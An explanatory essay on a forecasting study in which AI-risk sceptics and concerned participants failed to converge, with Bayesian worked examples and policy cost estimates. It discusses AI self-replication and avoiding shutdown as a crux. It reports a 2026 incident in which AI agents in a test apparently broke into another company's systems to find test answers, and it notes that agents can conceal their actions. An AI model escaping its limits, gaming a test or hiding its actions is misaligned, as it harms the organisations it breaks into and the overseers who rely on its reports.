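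The sceptics and concerned participants were forecasting an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks they read background material, debated online and held video calls in pairs, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

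| Median estimate of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Only one clearly gave a reason close to a sceptical argument, which was that they better understood how often other species had died out after humans appeared. The three who cited the political response were reacting to the news.

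By the end, each side could summarise the other's main arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the groups failed to converge. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement did notice that the sceptics' summaries left out the point that survival requires many things to go right. Small changes of mind are also common in such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

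Readers of the announcement disagreed about what the stalemate means. One said that a long argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, especially as the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds. Another said that the concerned side has to rely on theory because it is predicting a break with history, while sceptics can simply point out that nothing like this has happened. Both could be right, since a claim can be hard to support for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

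### The questions that divided them

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They wanted ones that would be answered by 2030, so that part of the argument could be settled fairly soon. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

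The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would keep their estimate of catastrophe at 25% if it happened, or lower it to about 22.8% if it didn't happen by 2030. Learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving about 95% of their disagreement.

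The researchers asked about each question separately, so several surprises together might have a larger effect. But different evidence would persuade each side. Concerned participants would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named AI-safety researchers halved their own, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Sceptics cared more about whether other superforecasters changed their minds. Each group trusted people like themselves, so it is hard to find a judge both would accept.

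Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that robots would be slow to catch up, that some important tasks would still need people, and that companies or governments might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

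The groups were closer on a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in life satisfaction.

| Median chance that AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each is a separate median. The two sides nearly agree about the risk over a thousand years and differ mainly about timing. Timing matters to a government because a danger that arrives in 2300 leaves generations to prepare. But the sceptics' 7.6% before 2100 is far above their 0.12% for existential catastrophe, so quoting only the smaller figure makes them sound much calmer about AI than they were.

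### How much the 2026 break-ins should change an estimate

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. The incident is some of the real-world evidence that sceptics had asked for.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated this attack as a serious warning, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said the three conditions for a loss of control (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had now come together in a real system. The panel also warned that although people stopped the attack, this doesn't show that they can reliably control AI agents.

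The panel's reading isn't entirely independent of earlier warnings, because Bengio also led the international report that set out much the same conditions. A sceptic could add that OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking skills with weakened safeguards, so the agents were doing something close to their assigned task. The incident is much stronger evidence about whether AI can escape its limits than about whether it could kill a tenth of humanity.

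Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much such evidence should matter. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't).

The last part is the likelihood ratio. Suppose there was a 90% chance of seeing break-ins like these in a world heading for catastrophe and a 30% chance in a world that isn't, which makes the ratio three. We can apply this to the 2022 tournament's estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100:

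- The superforecasters' 2.1% is odds of 2.1 to 97.9. Multiplying by three gives 6.3 to 97.9, or about 6%.
- The AI experts' 12% is odds of 12 to 88. Multiplying by three gives 36 to 88, or about 29%.

Both groups should become more worried, but the experts' odds remain about 6.4 times the superforecasters', as they were before the update. In percentage points, the gap grows from about 10 to 23, so people can respond reasonably to the same news and still seem further apart afterwards.

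The two sides also disagree about the factor of three. A sceptic might think break-ins were 75% likely even in a safe world, because companies often test new software badly. The factor would then be 1.2, and an estimate of 2.1% would rise only to 2.5%. Someone else might think an early, fairly harmless incident makes catastrophe less likely by prompting governments to act, which would make the factor less than one.

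| Likelihood ratio | 2.1% becomes | 12% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 12% |
| 3 | 6% | 29% |
| 10 | 18% | 58% |

The 2023 participants' answers show how wide this disagreement can be. If METR found dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a ratio of about ten. The concerned participants' median would not change, which implies a ratio of one. Some of them thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others were reassured that testers would have caught it in time.

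Even whether an event raises or lowers people's estimates can depend on how researchers ask. Rosenberg and colleagues twice asked about AI killing people in two separate events, with more deaths the second time. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they were supposed to spend about an hour, it was 17%, below their starting point of 25%. The group had only 11 people and the wording differed slightly, so the difference may be partly noise, but it is a reason to be cautious about anyone's likelihood ratio, including the three used here.

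### Choosing what to do without agreeing

Governments can act before the argument is settled. One of the sceptics thought a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policy response, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being ‘too damn high’". That is reasonable for cheap policies but goes too far for expensive ones, where the size of the risk affects how much is worth spending.

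Based on the 2026 panel's forecasts for 2030, the expected British toll from an AI catastrophe is about 6,900 deaths using the superforecasters' estimate and 21,000 using the experts'. Suppose a measure would cut the risk by 1%, and the government would pay £2 million to prevent one death. The measure would then be worth up to about £140 million on the superforecasters' figure and £410 million on the experts'. Both groups should support it if it costs £100 million, but they would disagree if it costs £300 million. The 1% is a guess, and Britain may not be able to reduce a global danger by that much alone.

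Some measures would be useful even if the catastrophe estimates were far too high. Hospitals could keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and officials could agree in advance who can order a data centre to disconnect a customer. Both would help against ordinary cyber attacks, which the British register already rates as fairly likely. They would also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test that policies should suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Englander would add that the policies should help if the risk is high, and better backups alone probably wouldn't stop a powerful AI system.

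For more expensive measures, governments could agree in advance on warning signs and what each one would trigger. This makes it harder for either side to reinterpret the evidence afterwards. A good sign must mean roughly the same thing to everyone. Very fast economic growth fails this test. When participants in the 2023 study were asked about world output growing by more than 15% in a year, ten said it would make them more worried about AI, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference.

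The wording must also be exact. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted the study on another forum, a reader complained that one of its detailed criteria was much harder for an AI system to meet than the others. One sceptic had the opposite worry, that a system might technically meet the METR criteria while "only barely" having the abilities.

In the 2026 break-ins, the agents got into another organisation's systems, but people eventually stopped them, so the incident doesn't clearly meet a test that includes avoiding shutdown. Without agreed wording, the two sides could disagree about whether the warning had come. A fair judge is also important. Since each group trusts its own experts, each could appoint half of a small panel before anything happens.

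Warning signs won't help if no clear one appears before the catastrophe. The UN panel said that AI agents can conceal their actions, so a dangerous system might pass the tests that governments rely on. This is a reason to include signs that are hard to hide, such as break-ins at other companies, and to set some thresholds low.

Sceptics can accept such an expensive commitment because they doubt they will have to pay for it. Suppose a government promised to spend £10 billion on emergency controls if METR's finding occurred by 2030. The median sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance, so they would expect the promise to cost £100 million on average. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, so they would expect an average cost of £2.5 billion, but they would also think the controls were much more likely to be needed.
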